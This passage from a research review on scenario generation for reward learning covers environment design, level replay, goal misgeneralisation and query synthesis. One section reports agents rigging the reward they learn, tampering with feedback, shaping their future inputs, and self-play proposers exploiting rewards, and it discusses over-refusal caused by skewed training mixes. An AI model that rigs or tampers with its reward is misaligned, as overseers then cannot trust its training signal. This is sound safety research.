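In the first experiment, an expert walked to the nearest of three goals while avoiding lava, and the learner could move obstacles. After two demonstrations in each of three mazes, the learner had located all three goals and most of the lava. Neither one fixed maze nor three random ones revealed all the goals, and some random mazes were impossible to solve.

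A second set of experiments used a continuous maze and three simulated robots. Each method was given 50 demonstrations. Kleine Buening and colleagues then trained new policies on the learned rewards and tested them in ten environments where the expert had never acted. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the expert gets 100.

| Task | Chosen environments | Random environments | One environment |
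|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 ± 2 | 53 ± 12 | 52 ± 7 |
| Hopper | 52 ± 4 | 56 ± 4 | 34 ± 4 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 ± 13 | 40 ± 11 | 16 ± 7 |
| Swimmer | 69 ± 12 | 53 ± 5 | 44 ± 8 |

On all four tasks, choosing environments beat using only one. But random variation did slightly better than deliberate choice on two of them, though the differences were well within the error margins. Variety seems to account for much of the benefit on these tasks. The experts were programs, so the results don't show whether people can demonstrate well in environments built to be informative.

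*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) brings the method closer to RLHF by asking people to compare behaviour. The system samples several possible rewards and works out the best route under each. It then searches for the environment and pair of routes with the highest information gain. Twenty-five people answered six questions per task with each of three methods. With CRED, the median correlation between learned and intended rewards was 0.97 for carrying coffee across a table and 0.78 for a delivery route. Random routes in randomised environments gave 0.75 and 0.57, although the difference on the coffee task was not statistically significant. Participants also found the designed questions less mentally demanding.

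This is good evidence that people can read designed scenarios and answer them consistently. However, the experimenters told participants which preferences to express, such as keeping the coffee away from electronics. That gave the study a known correct reward, but participants didn't have to work out what they wanted.

### When the learner has a stake in the answer

So far, the learner has asked questions only to find out more. If it will also be scored by the reward it learns, it can gain by learning one that is easy to earn. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) analyse agents that learn a reward and maximise it at the same time. In their example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. The banker's reward is 10 and the doctor's is 1.

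They define two properties that a learning process should have. It is *uninfluenceable* if the final reward depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not change. It is *unriggable* if the agent's choices cannot change the reward function it should expect to end up with, averaged over what might happen. Writing h for a complete history of actions and observations, this means that

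Σ P(h | policy) × (average reward function learned from h)

is the same for every policy, and remains so from any point along the way. If it differs between policies, the process is riggable. The same child can be in any of three positions, depending on the parents:

| What the parents would say | Type of process | Effect of choosing whom to ask |
|---|---|---|
| The same as each other | Uninfluenceable | None |
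| Either answer, independently and with equal chances | Unriggable but influenceable | May change the answer, in a direction the child can't predict |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor", as the child knows | Riggable | Decides the career |

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and every unriggable process has the same expected rewards and optimal behaviour as some uninfluenceable one, possibly over a larger set of environments. But that behaviour may not be what the designer wanted. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards but not the sides, so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. White and black each still have a 50% chance of being the side whose win is rewarded, so the process is unriggable. The agent would do best to make the swap, because losing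 on purpose is much easier than winning.

A riggable process can also lead an agent to "sacrifice reward with certainty", which means following a policy that is sure to do worse than some alternative under every reward it might learn. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy for an unriggable process never does this, but that for any riggable process, the best policy does so under some relabelling of the rewards. For example, if asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 point under either career, the child still asks her, because being a banker then gives a reward of 9, while asking the father leads to a reward of 1.

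They also tested the example in a small grid with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, taking the mother's answer as correct. When both parents would say "doctor", the agent learned to ask neither. It remained formally undecided and went directly to the money, expecting 4.9 points, but it scored −0.1 by the correct reward. When the parents' answers were independent, it asked the father because he was closer. It expected 5.2 points and earned an average of 2.45.

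Armstrong and colleagues propose defining the correct reward as the one the process would have produced under a fixed default policy, which here means going straight to the mother. An agent trained this way earned 0.9 in the first case and 5.0 in the second. However, designers have to specify the default carefully in advance. Armstrong and colleagues say that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

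### Does this apply to scenario generators?

Maximising information gain does not directly favour any particular answer. In the walled grid, the owner has a 56% chance of picking the apple, which would raise the probability that the pear is worthless from 50% to 89%, and a 44% chance of picking the pear, which would lower that probability to 0.3%. Weighted by the chance of each answer, the average is still 50%, as it must be for any question if the learner's model of the owner is correct. The regret objective does not favour a particular answer either.

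Asking questions can still change the person who answers them. In an experiment reported in *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people made everyday decisions with a chatbot. When the chatbot asked clarifying questions first, people spent less time checking its responses and accepted more of them unchanged, including wrong ones. The effect was on people's later judgements of responses, not on their stated preferences, but it occurred even though the chatbot had no incentive to influence them.

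The situation changes if the generator's training depends on how much reward the policy later earns. Suppose the robot will work in the walled grid. If it never asks about the pear, its best policy earns 4. If it learns the pear's true value, it earns 4 or 6, an average of 5, so it has a legitimate reason to ask. But if it can choose a rater or a wording that always makes the pear seem worth 8, its estimated reward is always 6. If the pear is worthless, its true reward is −2.

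Keeping the generator's training separate from the policy's score removes this direct incentive, but selection between training runs could bring it back. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested whether learners change their future inputs to make their own task easier. In one test, an agent could give up reward now to improve its next round, although its training counted only immediate reward. Agents trained with a basic policy-gradient method did not make this trade. When the researchers added an outer loop that replaced the worst learners with copies of the best, agents often made it. Agents trained with Q-learning sometimes made it even without an outer loop. A developer who repeatedly keeps whichever generator leads to the highest predicted reward would be running a similar outer loop by hand.

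No experiment with human raters appears to have tested whether a jointly trained generator comes to favour questions with convenient answers. The nearest large-scale evidence is from self-play, in which a proposer writes problems, a solver attempts them, and a program usually checks the answers. Proposers are seldom rewarded for making problems easy. *CompassPlay* (2026) explains that a common reward for the proposer is 1 minus the solver's success rate. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) gives the proposer no reward for problems that are too easy or too hard.

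But proposers exploit whatever reward they have. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) reports that they drift towards artificially complicated problems that teach the solver nothing. In *Survive or Collapse* (2026), Pu, Weng and colleagues had a solver predict the output of short programs and rewarded it for giving answers that agreed with each other. With a filter that admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice, accuracy rose from about 14% to 67%. Without the filter, it fell below 1%, even though the solver's answers came to agree almost perfectly. Agreement was easiest to reach on ambiguous problems, so these earned more reward than good ones. Rewarding the solver for correct answers instead did not prevent the collapse. This suggests that developers should screen out generated scenarios that a rater could not answer definitely, rather than rely on the reward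 to remove them.

Another safeguard is to separate what the agent does from what it asks about. In Uesato, Kumar and colleagues' *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), the agent takes one action and requests feedback on another, drawn independently from the same policy. If tampering raises every score by the same amount, it gives no action an advantage, so the average training update is the same as without tampering. In simulated 3D environments, standard agents tampered with their feedback and decoupled ones did not. But the proof assumes that the tampering doesn't depend on the question, which is false if a generator chooses the wording or the rater to get a particular answer.

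## Evidence from generated game levels and training environments

Researchers can study far more generated situations in games and simulators than human raters could ever judge. The program that runs the game also computes the reward, so an agent can practise on millions of levels, and researchers know what each level contained. These experiments can show how coverage and the mix of scenarios affect what an agent learns, but they can't test human judgement because they involve no raters or reward model.

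### How many levels an agent needs

In procedural content generation, a program builds game levels at random within rules set by a designer. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, used it to measure how much agents memorise levels instead of learning the game. In their game CoinRun, a character must get past obstacles from the far left of a level to collect a coin at the far right. They trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and tested them on new levels from the same generator. With fewer than 4,000 training levels, agents did much worse on new levels than on familiar ones, and the gap was still noticeable at 16,000. The agents that did best trained on a new level every time, about 2 million levels each.

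In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues extended the test to a suite of 16 games called Procgen. Agents had to train on as many as 10,000 levels before they did as well on new levels as on the training levels. Cobbe and colleagues also trained agents on a single fixed sequence of levels, roughly as researchers had long done with Atari games. The agents became competent at the first several levels, but tests on random sequences showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

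Both studies tested agents on levels from the same generator used to train them. Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018), in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, also tested agents on human-designed levels. In Frogs, a version of the arcade game Frogger, they made the generated levels harder as the agent improved. The trained agent won 57% of the hardest generated levels but none of the five human-designed ones. In another game, Solarfox, an agent trained on generated levels scored about as well on the human-designed ones. Whether the training carried over depended on how closely the generated levels resembled the human-designed ones. The roadside detector that had learned a game engine's texture had the same problem, and adding more levels from the same generator does not solve it.

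### A coin that never moves

In CoinRun, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on such levels and then moved the coin. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues found it in several tasks.

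| Task | Training levels | Test levels | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin anywhere | Ran to the end |
| Maze with cheese | Cheese in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the corner |
| Maze with a yellow line as the target | Yellow line | Red line and yellow gem | Chose the gem 89% of the time |
| Keys and chests, with a reward for each chest opened | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

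An agent that runs to the end of a level will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so a high score doesn't prove that it was aiming for the coin. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up paper, reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels with a moved coin, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the small difference may come from the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

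The critic, a second network that predicts how much reward the agent is about to earn, is the closest thing to a reward model in these experiments. In CoinRun, the critic predicted much more reward at the end of the level than elsewhere, and seeing a coin had no discernible effect on its predictions. The critic had also learned something slightly different from the agent. Its predictions were highest just in front of the end wall, but when Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through that wall, the agent went through every time it got there.

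The reward in these experiments was correct in every training level. Perfect human raters would not have helped, because every clip of the agent reaching the coin also showed it reaching the end of the level. Feedback cannot tell two goals apart if the generator never varies the feature that distinguishes them, as in the trolley cases where one track is empty.

A little variation in the training levels can be enough to improve what an agent learns. Langosco and colleagues' agent did far better when they placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of the level taught an agent to find them anywhere. More variation was needed in the maze, where the agent kept relying on the corner until the cheese could appear across quite a large area around it.

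In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built three grid-world tasks similar to those above and varied the share of levels in which the intended goal and its substitute called for different behaviour. When levels were drawn at random, agents pursued the wrong goal in two of the tasks until this share reached about 10%. In the third task, a share of 1% was enough to prevent this.

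They also give a reason why rare levels may have no effect. Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of levels, and a mouse that always runs to the corner scores 0 in those and 1 in the rest. Its average is 0.99, so training that only needs to get within 0.01 of the best possible average can stop there. A developer who knew which levels were informative could generate more of them, but usually nobody knows in advance what the wrong goal will be.

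### Searching for levels with high regret

Unsupervised environment design automates the search for useful levels. One process, the teacher, proposes levels, and an agent, the student, practises in them. If the teacher looked for levels where the student scored badly, it could propose impossible ones. Most methods therefore look for levels with high regret, meaning a large gap between the best achievable score and the student's score. A mouse that always runs to the corner has a regret of 1 when the cheese is somewhere else it could reach, but 0 when the cheese is behind solid walls.

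Measuring regret exactly requires knowing the best achievable score, which is rarely possible. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) introduced PAIRED, which estimates regret by training two students, the protagonist and the antagonist. The teacher earns reward for levels in which the antagonist outscores the protagonist. It gains nothing from impossible levels, because both students fail. As the protagonist improves, the teacher has to find harder levels. If all three reach an equilibrium, the protagonist has the smallest possible worst-case regret.

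In practice, PAIRED's teacher can find an easier way to earn reward. Jiang (2023) reports in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* that, in a car-racing game, the teacher often exploited accidental differences between the students and produced simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist.

*Prioritized Level Replay* (2020) describes a simpler method that selects levels from a random generator instead of training a teacher to build them:

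1. With a fixed probability, draw a new random level and let the student play it.
2. Score the level by how much the student seems to have left to learn there, and keep the highest scorers in a buffer.
3. Otherwise, replay a level from the buffer.

The chance of replaying a particular level is

(1 − ρ) × (its share by score) + ρ × (its share by time since last played)

The second term accounts for scores going out of date as the student improves. According to *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026), the scores usually come from rules of thumb. One common score measures how far the student's results exceeded the critic's predictions. A later version, from *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021), trains the student only on replayed levels and uses new ones only for scoring. This change gives the method an equilibrium guarantee like PAIRED's.

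Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested whether such methods prevent goal misgeneralisation. In the task with cheese in the corner, all of them worked when 1% of the generator's levels were informative, whereas training on random levels needed about 10%. The best version also edited promising levels and was given the exact regret. It worked in all three tasks at every nonzero share of informative levels they tried, down to one in 100,000.

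These methods can fail if neither the generator nor the editing ever produces an informative level, because replay then has none to select. They can also fail if the regret estimate is wrong. In a version of keys and chests, editing levels with estimated regret did worse than drawing levels at random. The estimate used the student's best score so far in a level as the best achievable score. In the informative levels, the student was unlikely to get a high score by chance, so the estimate missed much of the regret.

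Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume a reliable reward in the informative levels, which a system that relies on raters may not have. Suppose a reward model trained only on clips with the coin at the end had learned to reward running right. An agent that ran right would appear to have no regret in any level. Levels with a moved coin would get low scores, so the teacher would pass over them even though they most needed human judgement. The search for new scenarios therefore also needs a signal that doesn't come from the reward model, such as disagreement between several models or a deliberate preference for variety.

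### When a skewed curriculum does harm

A teacher that picks levels where the student's regret is high changes how often the student meets each kind of level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this needn't matter if the student can see everything relevant about the level. A policy whose worst-case regret is close to the minimum then does nearly as well as possible on any mix of levels. If some of the relevant information is hidden, the guarantee weakens by the amount of regret that no single policy can avoid.

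Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, work out when a skewed mix does harm. Let θ stand for the facts about a level, such as where the ice is on a road, and h for everything the student has observed so far. The expected value of a policy is

Σ P(θ | h) × (value of the policy if θ is true), where P(θ | h) ∝ P(θ) × P(h | θ)

The curriculum changes only P(θ), how common each kind of level is. If the student's observations determine θ, P(θ | h) is 1 for the true value and 0 for the rest, whatever the curriculum. If they leave θ uncertain, the curriculum changes what the student should expect. The harm arises when the best action depends on a fact that is hidden from the student when it chooses. Jiang and colleagues call this curriculum-induced covariate shift. Their analysis also assumes that the curriculum includes every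 kind of level that occurs in deployment.

The main example is a car on a road with black ice, which the driver can't see in advance. In the simulator, the share of icy road varies from track to track and averages about 6%. If the car has crossed ten sections and two were icy, the chance of ice on the next section is 3/26, or about 12%, given how common icy tracks really are. If the curriculum had made every share of ice equally common, the same experience would imply 3/12, or 25%. A car trained on that mix would drive too cautiously in ordinary weather. If the ice were visible, the mix would not bias the car, because it could slow down for icy sections and drive normally elsewhere.

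This condition matches the earlier result about reward models, where a skewed mix did not harm a model that received the type of case as an input. But whether the condition holds depends on the situation as well as the model, since a larger network can't help a driver who has no way to see the ice.

### The fruit task

Jiang and colleagues' first experiment isolates the effect. An agent makes its way through up to eight rooms, kicking down locked doors, and in the last room eats either an apple or a banana. Only one of them is correct in each level, and the agent can't tell which. The apple is worth 3 if it is correct, the banana is worth 10 if it is correct, and the wrong fruit is worth nothing. The apple is correct in 70% of levels, so the expected returns are:

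- always eat the apple: 0.7 × 3 = 2.1
- always eat the banana: 0.3 × 10 = 3.0

If q is the chance that the apple is correct, the apple is the better choice when 3q > 10(1 − q), which means q is above 10/13 (about 77%). A curriculum in which the apple was correct 80% of the time would therefore teach the agent to eat apples, and the agent would earn 2.1 in deployment instead of 3.0.

A teacher that maximises regret keeps changing q, the share of apple levels. When the agent always eats the banana, it has no regret in banana levels and a regret of 3 in apple levels, so the teacher selects apple levels. Once the agent switches to apples, its regret in banana levels is 10, so the teacher selects those. The teacher and agent reach equilibrium when q is 10/13 and the agent eats the apple 3 times in 13. This perfect minimax-regret agent limits its regret to about 2.3 in either kind of level, but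 in deployment it would earn only about 2.8, slightly less than an agent that always ate the banana.

In the experiment, level replay produced large swings in q and performed worst of the methods tested. An agent trained on random levels levelled off at a return of about 1.0, mainly because it seldom learned to get through all the rooms. The best method, which Jiang and colleagues call naive grounding, let the curriculum choose the number of rooms but always drew the correct fruit at its true frequency. Its agent learned to get through more rooms and ate the banana whenever it reached the end. Naive grounding's advantage over level replay was smaller when they set q to 0.5 or 0.3, further from the point where the best choice switches.

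### Correcting what the student learns from each level

Naive grounding has a drawback on icy roads. If the curriculum can't control the ice, the car gets little practice at handling it. Jiang and colleagues' second method, SAMPLR, lets the curriculum choose icy tracks but trains the student on what would have happened under the true distribution. At each step of a replayed track:

1. The program works out, from the ice the car has met so far and the true distribution, how likely each amount of ice is on the rest of the track.
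2. A second simulator copies the car's exact physical state and redraws the ice on the sections it hasn't reached, using those probabilities.
3. The second simulator carries out the car's next action.
4. The student learns from the reward and next state in the second simulator, which Jiang and colleagues call a fictitious transition.

The car therefore gets into the unusual positions that an icy track produces, but learns to act in them as if the road ahead had a realistic amount of ice. Importance weighting would address the same bias by giving over-represented levels less weight, whereas SAMPLR keeps the levels unchanged and replaces the outcomes.

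After training on simple tracks, the cars drove simulated Formula 1 circuits. The scores are averages over ten runs, and higher is better.

| Ice on the test track | Random levels | Level replay | Naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 94.7 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76.3 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% | −131.1 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

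SAMPLR did as well as naive grounding on the true distribution and better on unusually icy tracks, where the extra practice helped without making the car too cautious in ordinary conditions. Jiang and colleagues report statistically significant improvements at 40% ice and above. The evidence that uncorrected replay did harm is weaker. Uncorrected replay had the lowest average in every row, but it was never more than two standard errors below the average for random levels.

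Uncorrected replay showed the car less ice than random levels did, although the theory might suggest that a search for hard levels would show it too much. Jiang and colleagues say this is likely because cars can earn higher scores on ice-free tracks, so there is more reward to miss out on and the estimated regret is larger. Developers who use an automatic search to find hard cases therefore need to count how often the cases they care about appear in training.

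### Applying the correction to systems with raters

SAMPLR needs the true distribution of the hidden facts and a simulator that it can reset to an exact state. Jiang and colleagues gave it perfect versions of both. They suggest that a developer could instead estimate the distribution from samples or learn a model of the environment, but the icy-road results don't show how well either would work.

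A chat assistant also has to act without knowing all the relevant facts. When a user asks how to open a locked car, the assistant usually can't tell whether the user owns it. Suppose helping an owner is worth 1, helping a thief is worth −10, and refusing is worth 0. Helping everyone is then better than refusing everyone if fewer than one in eleven users who ask are thieves. If a generator designed to find misuse makes half of these users thieves, refusing everyone is better on the training mix. This may be one cause of over-refusal, in which a system declines harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones.

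To apply SAMPLR here, a developer would have to pause a conversation, resample the user's purpose according to how common each purpose really is, and observe the outcome. No simulator can do this exactly. A language model could play the user, but the mix of purposes would then depend on the model. The true mix is also unknown, because records of real use contain what people wrote but seldom why they wrote it. A rater would also have to judge each resampled outcome, or a reward model would have to predict its reward, whereas in a game the program computes the reward.

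For naive grounding, the developer would need only a rough estimate of how often each purpose lies behind a given kind of request. The generator could then vary the topic, wording and difficulty freely while keeping purposes in realistic proportions. This should work best for single questions, which resemble the fruit task in that the hidden fact affects how good the answer is but not what the assistant sees beforehand. Long tasks are more like the icy road, because the hidden facts affect events along the way and the system needs practice at handling the rare ones.

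### Does choosing levels beat drawing them at random?

Most comparisons of these methods use mazes and simple two-dimensional games. Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026), in *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, compared 14 curricula on five simulated four-legged robots, with 350 training runs in all. Eight numbers described each terrain, such as the slope, the height of the stairs and the width of the gaps. The robots trained on generated terrain, and Gilewicz and colleagues tested them both on new random terrain and on structured courses that no method had trained on. These are the success rates, in per cent, for six of the curricula on two of the robots, with the random terrain at a quarter of full difficulty:

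| Curriculum | Go1, random terrain | Go1, held-out courses | Barkour, random terrain | Barkour, held-out courses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random terrain at full difficulty | 34.9 | 30.2 | 20.9 | 22.3 |
| Random terrain, all easy | 61.6 | 38.6 | 59.5 | 28.3 |
| Terrain that gets harder after success | 62.3 | 45.8 | 60.1 | 42.8 |
| Level replay | 45.9 | 38.3 | 33.5 | 37.0 |
| Level replay scored by learnability | 45.1 | 40.5 | 31.1 | 45.2 |
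| PAIRED | 28.9 | 37.3 | 23.0 | 27.1 |

Much of the benefit on random terrain came from the levels being easy rather than from how they were chosen. Shrinking every slope and step to a tenth of its size worked about as well on these two robots as the more elaborate curriculum. On the held-out courses, however, the curriculum that adjusted its difficulty did much better than the one that was always easy. On three of the five robots, the best method on random terrain was not the best on the held-out courses.

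The results also qualify the idea that training scenarios should match deployment. Gilewicz and colleagues tested every method on random terrain at full difficulty. The first curriculum in the table trains on exactly that distribution, yet it did significantly worse than the best one on all five robots. Matching the distribution ensures that the student is optimizing its average performance over the right levels, but it may learn little from levels that it nearly always fails. A policy trained against a reward model has this problem too. The reward model itself doesn't have quite the same problem, since a rater can still provide information by comparing two bad attempts.

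No curriculum was among the best in all 20 combinations of robot and test. The one that made terrain harder after success was among the best in 13, and a method that edits replayed levels was among the best in 11. These counts are approximate because Gilewicz and colleagues did not correct for the number of comparisons, and some robots were still improving when training ended. For the Spot robot on random terrain at a quarter of full difficulty, all 14 methods were within 3.8 points of each other. The robots couldn't see the terrain ahead, so the harm Jiang and colleagues describe could have affected some results, but the benchmark did not test for it.

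### When the learner is the problem

Adaptive curricula choose levels using the student's own results, so a fault in the student can distort the choice. *Training Stability Under Adaptive Curricula* (Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues, 2026) studies this in Kinetix, a collection of generated physics tasks. It compares the priority that level replay gave each level with the level's learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the student's chance of solving it. Learnability is highest for levels the student solves half the time and zero for those it always or never solves.

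In the most complex tasks, replay kept prioritizing levels with low learnability, while the critic became worse at telling good outcomes from bad ones. Since the priorities depend on the critic's errors, a high score could mean that the critic was predicting badly rather than that the student had much to learn.

Obando-Ceron and colleagues then kept the same replay rule but changed the student. They limited the size of the network's weights and had the critic predict a spread of possible values instead of one number. The student solved more levels with the same amount of practice, and the replay rule assigned lower priorities. When they extended training on the simplest tasks from 2 billion steps to 5 billion, the original student's score fell, while the modified student's kept rising.

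They don't claim to have identified the cause, and the results come from one collection of tasks and one training algorithm. The changes also helped students that practised on random levels, so the fault is not specific to adaptive curricula. The results still complicate comparisons between generators. If a generator seems to stop being useful partway through training, the developer should check, before replacing it, whether a learner without this fault could still improve by training on its levels.

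## Experiments with synthesised behaviour and simulated or human raters

A program that computes the reward can score any level, however strange, but people can only judge situations they understand. The 1992 experiment with handwritten characters, mentioned earlier, failed for this reason.

### Digits at the edge of recognition

In *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries*, before using human raters, Baum and Lang tested a learner that reconstructs a neural network by choosing inputs and asking for the network's output. Baum had proved that the method works for networks with up to four hidden units, and in tests it learned far more complicated functions. On some large random networks, ordinary training from fixed examples still got a tenth of its training data wrong after 150 hours. The rater in these tests was the target network, so every answer was correct.

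The 1992 experiment used a version of the method on handwritten digits. The aim was to find where, on the line between an image of a 5 and an image of a 7, one digit turns into the other. If a person calls the halfway blend a 5, the boundary must lie between the blend and the 7, so the learner next asks about the midpoint of that half. Ten reliable answers would locate the boundary to within a thousandth of the original distance.

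Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997), in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries*, report that people labelled these blends very inconsistently. The original report, as quoted by Bary (2015) in *Learning Using Local Membership Queries*, describes a slightly different task. Baum and Lang expected people to make too many errors labelling one blend after another, so they had people scan through the blends with a mouse and click on an image "right at the edge of recognizability".

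The results were still poor. Three methods that learned from additional real digits all did better. So did a baseline that used no answers from people and put the boundary halfway between the two starting images, at right angles to the line joining them. Only a randomly tilted boundary through the midpoint did worse.

Bary objects that this is weak evidence about invented questions in general, because looking for the boundary between two digits is an unnatural task and the learner did not use further real examples. Both points are fair, but the difficulty is not limited to this interface, since a learner often gains most from questions near a boundary, where people are least consistent.

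One remedy is to let people decline to answer. Angluin and colleagues prove that a learner can still identify some simple classes of logical formula efficiently when some answers are "I don't know". In one version of their model, any label the finished classifier gives those cases counts as correct, because if a person can't tell whether a blur is a 5 or a 7, the classifier's label doesn't matter. This is reasonable for a blur that will never occur in use, but less reasonable for a real dilemma on which the rater is undecided. Another remedy is to let the learner make only small changes to real examples, such as replacing one word in a sentence.

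### Sentences that a person could label

According to *Active Learning with Multiple Views* (2011), text generated by a learner is highly unlikely to mean anything to a person. *Textual Membership Queries* (2018) generated text but used an accurate classifier in place of a human expert, because every run produced new sentences that someone would have had to label. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether a person would have understood the sentences.

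Schumann and Rehbein (2019), in *Active Learning via Membership Query Synthesis for Semi-supervised Sentence Classification*, used a human annotator. Their system learned to tell positive from negative sentences about films, starting from two examples, "good movie" and "bad movie". It used a variational autoencoder, a network trained on unlabelled sentences to compress each sentence into a short list of numbers and turn such a list back into a sentence. The learner searched the space of these lists for the boundary between positive and negative by repeated halving, much as in the digit experiment. It picked a point near its current boundary, and the autoencoder turned that point into a sentence.

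One experiment compared two ways of generating sentences with four ways of choosing real ones from a pool of 1.2 million. Each method got 500 questions in each of three runs. The annotator didn't know which method had produced a sentence and could skip any that were neutral or made no sense.

| Source of sentences | Skipped | Median time to label | Median length | Positive labels per negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
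| Generated, in varied directions along the boundary | 28.1% | 1.4 s | 4 words | 1.7 |
| Generated, following one direction at a time | 20.9% | 1.9 s | 5 words | 1.2 |
| Nearest real sentence, varied directions | 34.2% | 4.1 s | 9 words | 1.9 |
| Nearest real sentence, one direction at a time | 35.8% | 4.1 s | 10 words | 2.4 |
| Real sentence closest to the boundary | 39.0% | 4.2 s | 10 words | 2.1 |
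| Random real sentence | 36.8% | 4.1 s | 9 words | 2.6 |

The annotator skipped generated sentences less often than real ones and labelled them in less than half the time. Generated sentences therefore gave better results on a test set of real review sentences for the same annotation time. For the same number of questions, however, finding the real sentence nearest to each chosen point gave the best results, and the second method of generation in the table gave the worst.

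The generated sentences were readable partly because they were ordinary, with typical examples being "the acting is excellent" and "a complete mess". With the better of the two generation methods, 59% of the labelled sentences already existed in the pool. When Schumann and Rehbein compressed a generated sentence again with the autoencoder, its new position was some distance from the point the learner had picked, and the classifier did better when it trained on the new position. The annotator was therefore labelling a readable sentence near the point the learner had selected. In the digit experiment, people saw the exact blends, which were harder to judge.

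The evidence comes from one annotator, the first author, on a task with two possible answers. But it shows that a good enough generator can remove the problem that made the digit experiment fail.

### Searching for informative behaviour

A reward model for an agent needs judgements of behaviour that unfolds over time, such as a car leaving the road. Reddy and colleagues, whose trolley example opened the discussion of why a system might invent situations, built a method for this called ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimisation). A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions. The method has six steps:

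1. Record an agent acting in the training environment, with no rater involved, and train a generative model on the recordings. The model gives the probability of a starting state and of each next state after an action. Multiplying these together gives p(τ), a measure of how realistic a trajectory τ is.
2. Set up a reward model that classifies each step of a trajectory as good, neutral or unsafe and gives each class a fixed reward. It consists of four neural networks whose predictions the system averages. It starts from a few labelled demonstrations, which needn't be very good.
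3. Search for a trajectory that maximises J(τ) + λ log p(τ), where J is an acquisition function and λ sets how much realism counts. Do this once for each of four acquisition functions.
4. Ask the rater to label every step of the four trajectories.
5. Retrain the reward model on all the labels so far, and repeat from step 3 until the rater is satisfied with its predictions.
6. Deploy an agent that plans its actions using the learned reward.

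Ideally, J would measure how much an answer would improve the final agent's performance. That would require computing the best behaviour under every updated reward model, and the developer may not know where the agent will be deployed. The four acquisition functions are substitutes that are easier to compute.

| The search maximises | Purpose | Example from a car-racing game |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between the four networks | Get labels that are likely to change the model | The car drives to the edge of the road and slows down |
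| Predicted reward | Find bad behaviour that the model overrates | The car follows the road and takes a turn |
| The negative of predicted reward | Collect unsafe examples, which are otherwise rare | The car leaves the road as fast as it can |
| Distance from everything labelled so far | Cover the range of possible behaviour | The car stays still |

The second term of the objective penalises improbable trajectories, which limits how far the search can go to increase J. With λ = 0.1, a trajectory that is ten times less probable than another must score at least 0.23 higher on J to be chosen over it, because 0.1 × ln 10 is 0.23. With λ = 0, realism does not affect the search, apart from any limits built into the way it represents states. With what Reddy and colleagues write as λ = ∞, every state must be the one the model predicts from the previous state and action.

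Searching for situations with high predicted reward lets a developer catch reward hacking before deployment. In a navigation task, the first demonstrations showed neutral positions in the lower left of a map and good positions further up and to the right, inside a goal region. The reward model wrongly extrapolated high reward to positions beyond the goal, so the first situations generated to maximise predicted reward were in the far corner of the map. The rater labelled them neutral, which corrected the mistake before any agent had acted on it.

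### Results with simulated raters

Reddy and colleagues tested the method on three tasks with simulated raters. The first was to classify handwritten digits. The training environment contained only the digits 5 to 9, and the test environment only 0 to 4. In the navigation task, the agent had to reach a goal without entering a trap. It started far from the trap in training and close to it in the test. In the car-racing game, which the agent saw in overhead images, the training and test conditions were the same.

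Reddy and colleagues mainly compared ReQueST with methods that asked the rater only about behaviour that occurred in the training environment. ReQueST's final performance was at least twice as good. In navigation, its reward model recognised 100% of unsafe states, and the agent it trained never entered the trap. The other methods' reward models recognised none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time. The task was designed to produce this result, since an agent that starts in the opposite corner hardly ever meets the trap. The advantage disappeared when the digit and navigation models were tested in the training environment, where ReQueST did no better than the simpler methods and in some cases did worse.

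ReQueST did better in car racing even though the training and test conditions matched. The simpler methods produced repetitive questions and rarely showed the car off the road, so their reward models couldn't reliably distinguish good driving from bad. Removing the acquisition function that selects for low predicted reward reduced performance in this game more than removing any of the other three. This fits the earlier calculation in which over-representing rare emergencies lowered the average error.

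Optimising the questions also worked better than sampling them at random from the same generative model. Results were clearly better in car racing, and in the other two tasks the reward model learned from fewer labels.

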